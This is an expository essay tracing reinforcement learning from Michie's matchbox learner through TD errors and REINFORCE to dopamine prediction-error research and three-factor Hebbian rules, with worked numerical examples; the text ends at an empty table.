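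In the early 1960s, Donald Michie built a learner for tic-tac-toe out of matchboxes. Each box stood for one position in the game and held coloured beads, one colour for each possible move. Michie drew a bead at random to choose the move. After the game, he added beads to the boxes he had used or removed some, depending on the result. Suppose a box holds four beads of each of three colours, so each move has a 33% chance. Adding one bead of the colour he played raises that move's chance to 38%, and removing one lowers it to 27%. The result therefore acts as a signed teaching signal, though a crude one, because a good move in a lost game loses a bead along with the bad ones.

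Other pioneers used the language of reward to describe supervised learning. Frank Rosenblatt, and Bernard Widrow and Ted Hoff, wrote about rewards and punishments, but they gave their artificial neural networks the correct answer to each example. If a network outputs 3 and the teacher supplies 7, the program can calculate that the output should rise by 4. If the teacher supplies only a score, the program has to try other outputs to find out whether to go higher or lower. Sutton and Barto think that confusing supervised learning with trial-and-error learning is partly why few people studied the latter in the 1960s and 1970s. Widrow was one exception. In 1973, he and two colleagues changed his learning rule so that it could learn blackjack from wins and losses, and they called this "learning with a critic" instead of a teacher.

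### Klopf's reward-seeking neurons

The physiologist Harry Klopf did most to revive the idea. He argued in 1972, and at greater length in 1982, that researchers had lost sight of the drive to obtain some things and avoid others. He located this drive in single neurons. Under his "hedonistic neuron" hypothesis, excitatory input rewards a neuron and inhibitory input punishes it, and the neuron adjusts its synapses to get more excitation and less inhibition.

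Klopf's rule, like Hebb's, picks out the synapses that helped a neuron fire, but firing only makes them "eligible" for change. They strengthen if reward increases soon afterwards and weaken if punishment does. Two neurons could therefore fire together in the same way on two occasions, and their connection could strengthen after one and weaken after the other.

The mark is an eligibility trace, a temporary record at the synapse that allows a later signal to change it. Klopf thought the trace's shape should match the usual delay between a neuron's firing and the consequences that reach it. If most consequences take two seconds to arrive, the trace should peak at two seconds. Later programs mostly use a trace that starts at its peak and fades by a fixed fraction each step. Sutton and Barto regard this as a placeholder for Klopf's version.

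Klopf's ideas strongly influenced Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton at the University of Massachusetts. With Charles Anderson, they applied these ideas to a task that Michie and a colleague had used in 1968. In the task, a program pushes a cart left or right to keep a hinged pole upright. It receives only a failure signal, when the pole falls or the cart reaches the end of its track, and the push that caused the failure may have come many steps earlier. Barto, Sutton and Anderson (1983), in *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems*, showed that a system of two neuron-like elements could solve this task. One element, now called the actor, chose the pushes, while the other, the critic, learned to predict failure.

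### Reward as a number to maximise

The modern definition of reward comes as much from engineering as from psychology. In the 1950s Richard Bellman and others studied optimal control, the problem of how to steer a system to maximise or minimise some measure of its behaviour over time. Their solution, dynamic programming, calculates the value of each state of the system, which is the total of that measure a controller can expect from that state onwards. It normally requires a complete model of the system, including the probability of each possible next state, so it did not look like a theory of learning.

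In 1989 Barto, Sutton and Watkins described tasks with delayed consequences as sequential decision problems, which dynamic programming can solve when an accurate model is available. They showed that a learning algorithm similar to the pole-balancer's critic fits the same framework. Watkins also introduced Q-learning that year, which learns the value of each action in each state without a model. In 1991 Sutton, Barto and Williams presented reinforcement learning to control engineers as a simple, direct approach to the optimal control of systems whose behaviour is not fully known.

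In this framework the program, or agent, has to find a policy, a mapping from situations to actions, that makes the expected total of its rewards as large as possible. Jensen (2023), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience*, writes the total as

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the weight of later rewards. If γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 8.1. Jensen gives three interpretations of the discount. The agent may care more about the near future, the task may end at any step, or discounting may simply make the learning method less noisy.

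Sutton and Barto use the term "reward hypothesis" for the assumption that we can describe any goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. They support it with examples in which a designer rewards a walking robot in proportion to its forward motion, or gives a robot in a maze a reward of −1 for each step until it escapes. These examples show that the definition is flexible, but not that it covers every goal.

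The sign of such a reward has little to do with pleasure or pain. If a task never ends and γ = 0.9, adding 5 to every reward adds 5/(1 − 0.9) = 50 to the value of every state. The ranking of policies stays the same, even if the change makes every negative reward positive. In a task that can end, such a change may alter the ranking. Adding 2 to each reward in the maze turns −1 per step into +1 per step, and a robot that maximises the total would then do best by never leaving.

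Defining the field by its task also changed the meaning of its name. Sutton and Barto count any effective way of solving these problems as a reinforcement learning method, including dynamic programming with a complete model, which involves no trial and error. A psychologist who reads "reinforcement learning" as "learning by reinforcement" would expect it to name a mechanism.

### The temporal-difference error

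A reward that arrives only at the end of a task gives little guidance along the way. Psychologists knew that a stimulus paired with food can become a reinforcer itself, and Minsky may have been the first to see that this could help a machine. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 compared its evaluations of two successive positions and used the difference to correct the earlier one, so it could learn from a move that improved its position before the game ended. Sutton's 1988 paper on learning to predict identified the program as the earliest well-known use of this method.

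The general version starts from a consistency condition. Let V(now) be the predicted future reward from the current state and V(next) the prediction from the state that follows. If the predictions are correct, V(now) equals, on average, the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The temporal-difference (TD) error is the amount by which one step of experience departs from this:

δ = r + γV(next) − V(now)

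Jensen derives the learning rule by squaring this discrepancy and changing V(now) in the direction that makes the square smaller, while treating V(next) as fixed. The result is ΔV(now) = αδ, where α is the learning rate. Values learned this way spread backwards. The state just before a reward gains value first, and its value can then raise the value of the state before it.

In the pole-balancing task, let the reward be −1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. The values below are illustrative. A failure ends the attempt, so V(next) is 0.

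| Event | r | V(now) | V(next) | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pole starts to tip | 0 | −0.2 | −0.6 | −0.34 |
| The pole recovers | 0 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.42 |
| The pole falls unexpectedly | −1 | −0.2 | 0 | −0.80 |
| The pole falls as predicted | −1 | −1.0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first two rows the reward is 0, but δ is large enough for the program to learn from, and its sign depends on whether the situation has worsened or improved. In the last row the program receives the worst reward in the task, but δ is 0. Inferring the learning signal from the reward alone would give the wrong answer in three of the four rows.

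### The actor-critic update

Sutton and Barto describe a version of the actor-critic method that uses simple neuron-like units. Its actor rule is slightly more elaborate than the 1983 rule. Let x be the input to one synapse. The actor unit fires with probability p, and its output y is 1 if it fires and 0 if it does not. Each learning step goes as follows.

1. The inputs describe the current state. The critic computes V(now) from them, and the actor computes p.
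2. The actor fires or stays silent, which determines the action.
3. Each synapse updates its eligibility trace. The old trace shrinks by a fixed fraction, and the synapse adds something new to it. In the critic the new part is x. In the actor it is (y − p)x.
4. The environment supplies the reward r and the next state. The reward enters the calculation only here.
5. The critic computes V(next) and combines it with r and V(now) to get δ. This turns the reward into a reinforcement signal.
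6. Every synapse in both units changes its weight by α × δ × its own trace.

The actor receives only δ, not the reward itself. The term y − p is the unit's output minus its probability of firing. If p = 0.5 and x = 1, firing adds 0.5 to the trace and silence adds −0.5. Suppose the unit fires and the synapse then has no input for two steps, with the trace halving at each step from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125. If δ is then −0.4 and α = 0.1, the weight changes by 0.1 × (−0.4) × 0.125 = −0.005, which makes firing in that situation slightly less likely. If the unit had stayed silent, the trace would have been −0.125 and the same δ would have raised the weight by 0.005, so the direction of the change depends on both δ and what the unit did.

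The actor and critic use the same δ for different purposes. The critic's updates bring δ closer to 0 by making its predictions more accurate, while the actor's updates make actions with a positive δ more frequent. The critic's trace does not depend on whether the critic's own unit was active, so its rule is not Hebbian in the sense of requiring the sending and receiving units to be active together. The actor's rule depends on the activity of both units and on δ. Sutton and Barto relate both rules to Hebb's proposal because in each, the change at a synapse depends on several factors acting together. Neuroscientists later found that dopamine neuron activity resembles δ, which made the actor-critic method a popular model of the brain.

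### Williams's REINFORCE rule

The actor's term (y − p)x follows from the aim of maximising reward. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) introduced a family of rules that change weights, on average, in the direction that raises expected reward. These rules are now called policy gradient methods, and their descendants help to train current language models. The derivation of (y − p)x is short for a single on-off unit with one input.

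The unit fires with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−wx)), so a larger weight makes it more likely to fire when x is positive. A small increase in w raises p at the rate p(1 − p)x. Let r₁ be the average reward after firing and r₀ the average reward after silence. The expected reward is then

pr₁ + (1 − p)r₀

and its slope with respect to w is

(r₁ − r₀) p(1 − p)x

A program given both r₁ and r₀ could follow this slope directly. But on any one trial the unit either fires or doesn't, so the program receives only one of the two rewards.

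Williams's solution uses the slope of the log probability of what the unit did. If the unit fired, this is the slope of ln p, which equals (1 − p)x. If it stayed silent, it is the slope of ln(1 − p), which equals −px. Both are cases of (y − p)x. When this is multiplied by the reward and averaged over the two outcomes, firing contributes p × r₁ × (1 − p)x and silence contributes (1 − p) × r₀ × (−p)x. Their sum is (r₁ − r₀)p(1 − p)x, which is the slope of the average reward. The program can therefore follow that slope on average without calculating it.

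The full rule also subtracts a baseline b from the reward:

Δw = α(r − b)(y − p)x

The baseline b does not affect the average update as long as it does not depend on y, because y − p averages to 0. The name REINFORCE is an acronym that describes the three factors, where α is the "nonnegative factor", r − b is the "offset reinforcement" and (y − p)x is the "characteristic eligibility".

Suppose p = 0.5, x = 1, α = 0.1 and b = 0, and the unit gets a reward of 1 for firing and 0 for staying silent. If it fires, the weight rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If it stays silent, the weight doesn't change because the reward is 0. The average change is 0.025.

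With a baseline of 0.5, the update after firing is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.025. The update after silence is 0.1 × (−0.5) × (−0.5), also 0.025. The average is the same as before, but the update no longer varies from trial to trial. The unit now learns from silence too, because a reward of 0 is worse than the baseline.

A baseline can increase the spread instead of reducing it. If the unit has already learned to fire 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.9, which seems a natural choice for b. With b = 0.9, the update is 0.001 after firing and 0.081 after silence. With b = 0, it is 0.01 after firing and 0 after silence. The average update is 0.009 in both cases, but the standard deviation is eight times as large with b = 0.9. A baseline of 0.1 would remove the variation. In practice, baselines often help a great deal, and Sutton and Barto show a simulated agent in a short corridor learning much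 faster with one. They suggest using the predicted value of the current state as the baseline. Replacing b with V(now), and r with r + γV(next), gives the δ of the actor-critic method.

The rule can be tested in the way proposed earlier for a rate modifier, by keeping the activity of both neurons fixed and varying only the reward. If the unit fires with p = 0.5, x = 1 and b = 0.5, a reward of 2 raises the weight by 0.075, a reward of 1 raises it by 0.025, and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.025. So reward scales the update and can also reverse it.

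However, maximising reward does not require a signal that can go negative. With b = 0 and rewards of 0 or 1, r can only scale the update, as a rate modifier would, but the unit still learns to fire because y − p is negative whenever it is silent. The simple Hebbian term xy is never negative. If the rule is Δw = αrxy and the unit receives a reward of 1 whether it fires or not, the weight rises by 0.1 after firing and stays the same after silence. The unit therefore fires more and more, although firing brings no extra reward. Under REINFORCE with b = 0, the changes are +0.05 and −0.05, which cancel out. The view that reward only sets the rate is therefore compatible with a non-negative reward signal, but it requires a local rule that can also weaken connections in the right cases.

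Williams also proved that the rule works for a whole network of such units when every unit receives the same reward, even if only the last layer's output affects that reward. A single broadcast number can therefore be enough to train a network, but learning is slow because each unit's effect on the reward is mixed with the effects of all the others and takes many trials to detect. Sutton and Barto note that backpropagation, which calculates an individual error for each unit, is considerably faster.

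### What the two words mean in the 2018 textbook

In his abstract, Williams called the quantity to be maximised "expected reinforcement". The 1983 paper used "reinforcement" for both the failure signal and the critic's output. Sutton and Barto's 2018 edition distinguishes reward signals from reinforcement signals and calls the distinction "crucial" for comparisons with the brain.

The reward signal in the textbook is a number, r, which together with the environment defines the problem the agent has to solve. Sutton and Barto use "reward" for this signal rather than for an object or event such as a drop of juice. They compare r to a signal inside an animal's brain, which a memory or a hallucination could also trigger. But they think a brain is unlikely to contain one master signal of this kind, and they treat r as a summary of many systems that assess what is good or bad for the animal.

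A reinforcement signal is whatever directs the changes an algorithm makes. Sutton and Barto's most exact definition is a number that "multiplies (possibly along with some constants) a vector" to determine an update. In the actor-critic method this number is the TD error, δ. In REINFORCE without a baseline it is the reward itself or, in longer tasks, the sum of later rewards. Values are predictions of total future reward. Prediction errors, including the TD error, are differences between what the agent expected and what it got.

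These terms can apply to the same number, because some describe what it measures and others describe what it does. When the pole starts to tip, −0.34 is a prediction error because of how the critic calculated it, and a reinforcement signal because it multiplies the updates. A program could calculate the same error without learning from it. The labels also depend on what counts as the agent. Sutton and Barto point out that if we treat each actor unit as a separate agent, δ is in effect that unit's reward.

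The textbook keeps the psychological idea that reinforcement produces a lasting change in behaviour, and that not every reinforcer is a reward for something the animal did, since food strengthens a conditioned reflex whatever the dog does. But it extends "reinforcement" to weakening as well as strengthening, as some psychologists had. Sutton and Barto admit that this conflicts with the everyday meaning of "reinforce".

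This makes Skinner's "negative reinforcement" easy to misread. Suppose a rat receives a shock that will continue until it presses a lever, so that V(now) = −5. When it presses, the shock stops at once, and both r and V(next) are 0. The TD error is +5, and the rat becomes more likely to press. Skinner would call this negative reinforcement even though the reinforcement signal is positive.

Machine learning also gave up Skinner's test for a reinforcer, which was whether behaviour increases. A designer decides what the reward is before learning begins, and it remains the reward even if it has no effect. In one of Sutton and Barto's exercises, a robot gets +1 for escaping from a maze and 0 at all other times, with no discounting. It receives the +1 at the end of every run but does not learn to escape any faster, because the total is 1 whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand. The +1 is a reward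 by the field's definition, although Skinner would not have called it a reinforcer of fast escapes.

The two vocabularies can give errors of opposite sign for the same event. *Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture notes by Cohen, Jagadish and colleagues on modelling human and animal learning, defines the Rescorla-Wagner error as the reward minus the sum of the predictions. That works for food, but in Kamin's experiments the outcome was a shock, and λ = 1 meant that the shock occurred, not that the rat valued it. If a rat's prediction is 0.4 and the shock comes, the Rescorla-Wagner error is 1 − 0.4 = +0.6. If the shock is instead counted as a reward of −1 and the rat expects −0.4, the reward prediction error is −1 − (−0.4) = −0.6. A neuron that fires less after an unexpected shock could be signalling the second error, but one that fires more could be signalling either the first error or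 surprise of any kind.

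## Dopamine from pleasure signal to prediction error, 1954 to 2013

### Self-stimulation and pleasure

In the early 1950s the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner implanted electrodes in the brains of rats in Donald Hebb's laboratory at McGill University. According to the National Academy of Sciences' *Biographical Memoirs* (1999), Olds gave a rat quarter-second bursts of current in an open field and noticed that it kept returning to where it had last received one. Olds and Milner then tested rats in a Skinner box, where a rat could switch on the current itself by pressing a lever.

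Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area and other regions*, used Skinner's term for the finding, which left open whether the rats enjoyed the current. In one early survey of 76 electrode sites, rats stimulated themselves at 36 and avoided stimulation at 11. Olds later pointed out that self-stimulation was a problem for Hull's drive-reduction theory, since the animals worked to turn on the current, not only to relieve discomfort.

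Many readers drew a bolder conclusion. Norgren (2015), in *James Olds and Pleasure in the Brain*, writes that the two men "brought pleasure into the brain". Researchers later found that some of the best sites for self-stimulation lay along the pathways of dopamine neurons. These neurons sit in two small midbrain regions, the ventral tegmental area and the substantia nigra. Their axons run to the frontal cortex and to the striatum, a large structure deep in the forebrain that includes the nucleus accumbens. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine*, a 2025 review, reports that blocking dopamine with drugs or lesions disrupted self-stimulation. Cocaine and amphetamine, by contrast, prolong dopamine's effects.

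The psychologist Roy Wise combined these findings in the anhedonia hypothesis, named for the inability to feel pleasure. It held that dopamine produces the pleasure of food, sex and drugs, and that an animal whose dopamine receptors are blocked stops working for food because it no longer enjoys it. Wise later retracted the claim, but by then journalists were calling dopamine the brain's pleasure chemical.

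The meaning of "reinforcement" shifted in the same way. Berridge and Robinson (1998), in *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, complain that neuroscientists often used the word as a synonym for pleasure without saying so. For example, some researchers gave animals a dopamine blocker and saw them press a lever more often for a drug. They concluded that the drug had become less reinforcing, although by Skinner's definition more pressing means more reinforcement.

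### Liking, wanting and learning

Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, at the University of Michigan, looked for a measure of pleasure that did not depend on how hard an animal works. Choosing, eating and lever pressing show that an animal wants something, and experimenters usually infer that the animal also likes it. Facial reactions are a more direct measure of liking. Babies react differently to sweet and bitter tastes on the day they are born. Rats stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste sugar, and gape and shake their heads when they taste bitter quinine. An experimenter can run the liquid straight into a rat's mouth through a tube, so the rat reacts to the taste without having to seek it.

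Berridge and Robinson used a toxin to destroy dopamine neurons in rats, removing up to 99% of the dopamine in the nucleus accumbens and the rest of the striatum. Rats with this much damage can still walk, chew and swallow, but they starve in front of food unless someone feeds them. The rats still reacted normally to both sugar and quinine, although sugar should have lost its appeal if dopamine produced pleasure. Diazepam, a sedative that makes tastes more pleasant to rats, still had its usual effect.

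Like normal rats, the depleted rats also learned to find an unfamiliar taste disgusting if they fell ill after tasting it. This helps answer the objection that the facial movements are mere reflexes, since a fixed reflex to sweetness would not have changed with experience.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that reward has at least three components: liking, wanting and learning. They linked dopamine to wanting, which they also call incentive salience. Incentive salience turns a neutral cue into something that attracts attention and that the animal will work to get. They put "liking" and "wanting" in quotation marks because they think both processes can occur without conscious feeling.

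The evidence against the pleasure hypothesis is strong, but the evidence about learning is narrower. Dopamine could matter for learning that a light predicts juice or that a lever delivers food, but not for learning to dislike a taste. However, Tolman's distinction between learning and performance also applies, since a rat without dopamine may know how to get food but not want it. FitzGerald, Dolan and Friston (2015), in *Dopamine, reward learning, and active inference*, note that a large body of data shows that dopamine depletion mainly impairs performance.

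### Recordings from single neurons

Wolfram Schultz, at the University of Fribourg, spent more than a decade recording from single dopamine neurons in awake monkeys. The neurons fired a short burst when a monkey touched a morsel of apple or received a drop of juice. Different rewards produced the same response, but a puff of air on the hand or salt water in the mouth did not. In any one test, 55 to 80% of the neurons responded this way. Unfamiliar stimuli also triggered bursts, usually for only a few presentations.

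In one task a monkey had to touch a lever after a small light came on, and then received juice. In 1997 Schultz, Dayan and Montague, in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, described three patterns:

- Before training, most of the neurons fired after the juice.
- After several days of training they fired when the light came on, and no longer responded to the juice.
- If the trained monkey made a mistake and got no juice, the neurons fired less than usual at the moment when the juice would have come, over a second after the light.

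The second pattern is hard for the pleasure hypothesis to explain, because the neurons did not respond to juice that the monkey presumably enjoyed. Berridge and Robinson allow that a burst might briefly exhaust the neurons, or that thousands of repetitions might have made the task a habit that no longer gave pleasure. Neither possibility explains the third pattern, in which the neurons reacted at the time juice was due even though none came.

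In 1992, Schultz concluded that dopamine neurons respond to stimuli that alert the animal and grab its attention. He later came to interpret the recordings as prediction errors through his collaboration with Peter Dayan and Read Montague, theorists who knew Sutton and Barto's work on TD learning.

### The three cases as TD errors

The TD error is δ = r + γV(next) − V(now). Let the juice be a reward of 1 and γ = 1, so there is no discounting. The monkey cannot tell when the next light will come, so we take the prediction before the light to be 0. After training, the prediction is 1 from the light until the juice is due.

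| Case | When the light comes on | During the wait | When juice is due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, juice comes | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 0 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 0 = +1 |
| Trained, juice comes | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 1 + 0 − 1 = 0 |
| Trained, juice omitted | 0 + 1 − 0 = +1 | 0 + 1 − 1 = 0 | 0 + 0 − 1 = −1 |

A burst matches +1, normal firing matches 0, and the dip matches −1. The Rescorla-Wagner rule also gives the values in the last column, but it cannot explain the burst at the light because it treats a whole trial as one event.

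A small example shows how the error moves from the juice to the light. The wait is split into two moments, each with its own prediction, and the learning rate is 0.5.

| Trial | Error at the light | Error midway | Error at the juice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.125 |

The errors on each trial add up to 1, and with more training nearly all of that total falls at the light. Schultz and colleagues simulated a longer version with cues at steps 10 and 20 and a reward of 1 at step 60. The response ended up at step 10, the earliest reliable sign of the reward. They also predicted that if a monkey learns that one light leads to a second light and then to juice, leaving out the second light should produce a dip when it was due.

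All of this depends on the assumption that the light starts a series of internal signals, one for each later time step, each with its own weight. Schultz and colleagues admitted that almost nothing was known about how a brain might do this. In recordings that they cite, juice that came half a second late produced a dip at the usual time and then a burst, as the equation predicts. Juice that came half a second early produced a burst and no dip afterwards. But if the light's internal signals continue after the early juice, they still predict juice at the usual time, and the equation gives −1 when none arrives. To match the recordings, the modeller has to add a rule that early juice cancels the rest of the prediction.

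The weights in the model change according to

Δw = α x δ

summed over the time steps of a trial, where x is one of the light's internal signals and α is the learning rate. So the learning rate and the dopamine signal are separate factors, and dopamine is the one that can be negative. Like the critic's rule in the actor-critic method, this one is not Hebbian in the usual sense. Schultz and colleagues remark that the system "stores predictions rather than correlations".

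A neuron cannot fire a negative number of spikes, so the model treats its firing as δ plus a baseline rate. If the baseline is 5 spikes per second, a dip can remove at most 5, while a burst can add many more. The signal is therefore signed only if the receiving synapses change in opposite directions in response to dips and bursts. If they instead changed faster with more dopamine and slower with less, the same firing pattern would modify the learning rate. Recordings from dopamine neurons cannot show which happens, because that depends on how the receiving synapses respond.

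### Why "the brain's reward signal" misleads

In all three cases, dopamine matches δ rather than reward or value. When the juice reaches the trained monkey, r is 1, but dopamine does not change. During the wait, the value is 1, and again dopamine does not change. When the light comes on, there is a burst of dopamine, although the monkey has received nothing. Because δ multiplies the weight changes, dopamine is a reinforcement signal in Sutton and Barto's terms. Reward is one of the inputs from which the brain would have to compute δ.

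Even specialists blur the distinction between reward and reward prediction error in their wording. Schultz (2013) writes "reward signals" in the title, *Updating dopamine reward signals*, but "reward prediction error signals" in the abstract. *Addiction as a disorder of belief*, a paper on the philosophy of addiction, states more precisely that dopamine firing tracks the error "rather than reward itself".

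The shorthand causes errors if a programmer takes it literally and feeds recorded dopamine into a TD algorithm as the reward, r. When a trained monkey gets its juice as expected, dopamine stays at baseline because the brain has already subtracted the expected reward, so the program receives r = 0. The program then subtracts the expectation again and calculates a prediction error of 0 + 0 − 1 = −1, as it would if the juice had never come. As a result, it starts to unlearn a correct prediction.

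The error account also offers a new explanation of self-stimulation. With ordinary juice, δ shrinks as the prediction improves, so learning stops. If an electrode produces an error of 1 at every press, whatever the rat predicts, and α = 0.1, the value of pressing rises by 0.1 each time and never levels off. The rat would press more and more even if it felt no pleasure. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, mention a similar explanation of drug addiction but note that it remains disputed.

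### From correlation to cause

Blocking was a harder test than simple conditioning because it separates pairing from prediction. In 2001 Pascale Waelti, Anthony Dickinson and Schultz taught monkeys that one picture predicted juice, then added a second picture beside it and gave the same juice. Other trials paired two new pictures with juice. *The Dopamine Prediction Error* (Nasser, Calu and colleagues, 2017) reports that the monkeys later responded less to the added picture, which was the blocked one, than to a control picture from the other trials. Their dopamine neurons fired at the control picture but not at the blocked one.

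But this was still a correlation, and the neurons' firing might have reflected what the monkeys had learned without causing it. Drugs that alter dopamine act for minutes or hours, so they could not show what a burst at a single moment does.

Optogenetics provided the necessary precision. Researchers use a virus to make chosen neurons produce a light-sensitive protein, then make those neurons fire by shining a laser through an optical fibre. Kim, Baratta and colleagues found in *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward* (2012) that brief activation of dopamine neurons was enough to reinforce an action in mice. This was a much more selective version of the Olds and Milner experiment, but it left the same ambiguity, because a mouse would repeat the action whether dopamine signalled a prediction error or was simply rewarding.

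Steinberg, Keiflin and colleagues (2013), in *A Causal Link Between Prediction Errors, Dopamine Neurons and Learning*, put the laser into a blocking experiment, where the natural error should be close to 0. For about two weeks their rats learned that a 30-second sound meant they could get sugar water by putting their heads into a port. For the next four days a flashing light accompanied the sound, and the sugar was the same. The rats had no reason to learn about the light. The experimenters compared three groups:

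| Group | Light-sensitive dopamine neurons | When the laser came on | Number of rats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Yes | With the sugar | 9 |
| Unpaired | Yes | Between trials | 9 |
| Genetic control | No | With the sugar | 10 |

The next day, the experimenters presented the light alone, without sugar or laser, and measured how much more time the rats spent in the port during the light than just before it. On the first trial, the paired rats responded more than either control group. The extra dopamine had unblocked learning about the light. The same stimulation between trials did not have this effect, so the timing of the dopamine mattered.

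The study's central result is less solid than Dudhabhate and Costa's label "instant classic" suggests. Averaged over all three test trials, the difference between groups just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.055). A preliminary experiment without lasers had shown the opposite pattern, with a clear blocking effect over three trials but not on the first. The difference may have faded because the rats quickly learned that the light alone brought no sugar.

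Steinberg and colleagues found further support in two more experiments. They trained rats to expect sugar after a sound, then replaced the sugar with water in one experiment and with nothing in the other. Control rats soon lost interest. Rats that received laser stimulation when the sugar was due kept going to the port where it had been delivered, though less than before. Some of the difference between the groups remained the next day without the laser, so the stimulation had changed what the rats learned as well as how they behaved at the time.

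The experimenters also checked whether the laser simply made the sugar more rewarding, which would have created an ordinary prediction error. They gave rats grape and tropical punch drinks and paired one flavour with stimulation, but the rats did not come to prefer it. *Dopamine Neuron-Specific Optogenetic Stimulation in Rhesus Macaques* (2016) reports that monkeys, by contrast, valued a cue more when it predicted juice plus stimulation than when it predicted the same juice alone. The two results are compatible if dopamine adds value to the preceding cue rather than to the taste of the drink.

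### An error or a faster learning rate?

The unblocking result fits the idea that added dopamine acts as a positive error, but a change in learning rate could produce it too. Suppose the sound already predicts 95% of the sugar, which leaves an error of 0.05, and the learning rate is 0.1. Without the laser, the light gains 0.005 on a trial. If the laser adds 0.45 to the error, the light gains 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the laser instead multiplies the learning rate by ten, the light gains 1 × 0.05, also 0.05. The Hebbian formula ηMxy also gives 0.05 if η = 0.1, both neurons are active, and the laser raises M from 0.05 to 0.5.

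The extinction experiments are more informative. When the sugar disappears, the error is −1, and the association between sound and sugar should weaken by 0.1 on the first trial. If the laser adds 0.45 to the error, the loss falls to 0.055. If it multiplies the learning rate by ten, the association should vanish on that trial. The stimulated rats lost interest more slowly, so the laser did not merely speed up learning from a signed error. The Hebbian account could still explain this result, because the sound and the visit to the port occurred together, and extra dopamine could have strengthened that link even though no sugar came.

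Nasser and colleagues describe a later experiment that tested the other direction by silencing dopamine neurons. Rats first learned that two cues each predicted a food pellet. They then got both cues together with the two pellets they expected, while a laser briefly silenced their dopamine neurons. Afterwards they responded less to both cues. A lower learning rate alone should have left a correct prediction unchanged, so this result favours a signed signal. A Hebbian account can explain the result only if connections weaken on their own when dopamine is low, but then dopamine would help determine the direction of learning.

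It is also uncertain what the animals learn from a dopamine burst. In the TD account, dopamine gives value to a cue. *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning* (2020) reports three experiments in which rats received dopamine stimulation while they learned how events followed one another. The cues became associated with the later events, including events that had no value, but did not gain value of their own. This gives some support to the claim that learning is mainly associative, although it doesn't show that the associations form by Hebb's rule.

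Finally, the stimulation in 2013 lasted much longer than a natural burst, which takes about 200 milliseconds. The laser ran for one second at a time in the unblocking experiment and three seconds in the extinction experiments. Coddington, Lindo and Dudman (2023), in *Mesolimbic dopamine adapts the rate of learning from action*, argue that unnaturally strong stimulation can act as an error even if natural bursts set a learning rate. They also point out that most experimenters stimulate dopamine neurons without regard to what the animal is doing, and in that case the error and learning-rate accounts both usually predict more learning. The predictions differ when the stimulation falls on trials where the animal has done worse than expected, because a faster learning rate would make it learn more from the failure, while a positive error would offset the negative error.

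## Hebbian rules with a third factor, 1997 to 2025

### The delay before a reward

A Hebbian rule links events milliseconds apart, but a rat that presses a lever may wait seconds for its food. Izhikevich (2007), in *Solving the distal reward problem through linkage of STDP and dopamine signaling*, explains why this delay is hard for a brain to handle. By the time the reward comes, the spikes that led to it are over and many other neurons have fired. Dopamine then reaches many synapses at once, most of which had nothing to do with the reward. Psychologists call this the distal reward problem, and it is a form of the credit assignment problem that Minsky named.

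Klopf had proposed that a synapse keeps a temporary record of its activity. In 1997 Uwe Frey and Richard Morris found signs of such a record in the hippocampus, a region essential for forming new memories. Synapses that received strong stimulation became stronger and stayed that way, while the effect of weak stimulation faded within an hour or two. But weakly stimulated synapses also stayed strong if other inputs to the same neuron received strong stimulation, even an hour later. The weak stimulation must have left a "tag" on the synapses. Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, compare these tags to eligibility traces, but note that tags last about an hour, whereas models of reward learning typically use traces of a few hundred milliseconds.

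### The trace and the modulator

A three-factor rule uses two equations. The joint activity of the two neurons builds up a trace e, which then fades:

de/dt = η x y − e/τ

The time constant τ sets how quickly the trace fades. After τ seconds about 37% of it is left. A modulating signal M then turns the trace into a change in the weight:

dw/dt = M e

Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, allow the trace equation to use more complicated functions of presynaptic activity x and postsynaptic activity y, with their plain product as the simplest case. While the third factor M is 0, the weight stays the same however often the neurons fire together. If M is negative, a positive trace lowers the weight, so M can affect both the speed and the direction of learning. Whether M is a rate modifier or a signed teaching signal depends on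 the values it can take.

The concentration of a chemical cannot be negative, but Gerstner and colleagues describe two ways a brain could produce an M that can be positive or negative. It could use the difference between a neuromodulator's current level and its average. Or it could use two neuromodulators, one for positive values and one for negative, much as the retina has separate cells that signal light switching on and off.

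### Izhikevich's solution

Izhikevich simulated 1,000 spiking neurons with about 100,000 synapses. The details are in a patent he filed in January 2012 under the same title, as a continuation of a December 2007 application. The model uses spike-timing-dependent plasticity (STDP), the effect seen in brain slices where the order of firing determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens. In the model, however, the order of firing changes only the trace, which rises if the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and falls if it fires just after.

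Izhikevich picked one synapse at random in a simulated network. Whenever its receiving neuron happened to fire within about 10 milliseconds after its sending neuron, the program released dopamine throughout the network one to three seconds later. The chosen synapse reached the maximum strength the model allowed. The other 79,999 synapses from excitatory neurons received the same dopamine but did not strengthen consistently.

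Suppose one pairing raises the trace to 1, and the trace decays with a time constant of one second. The dopamine pulse starts at a height of 1 and fades with a time constant of 0.2 seconds, the value in Izhikevich's model. The total of M × e over the pulse is then one sixth of the trace left when the dopamine arrives.

| Delay before dopamine | Trace left | Change in weight |
|---|---|---|
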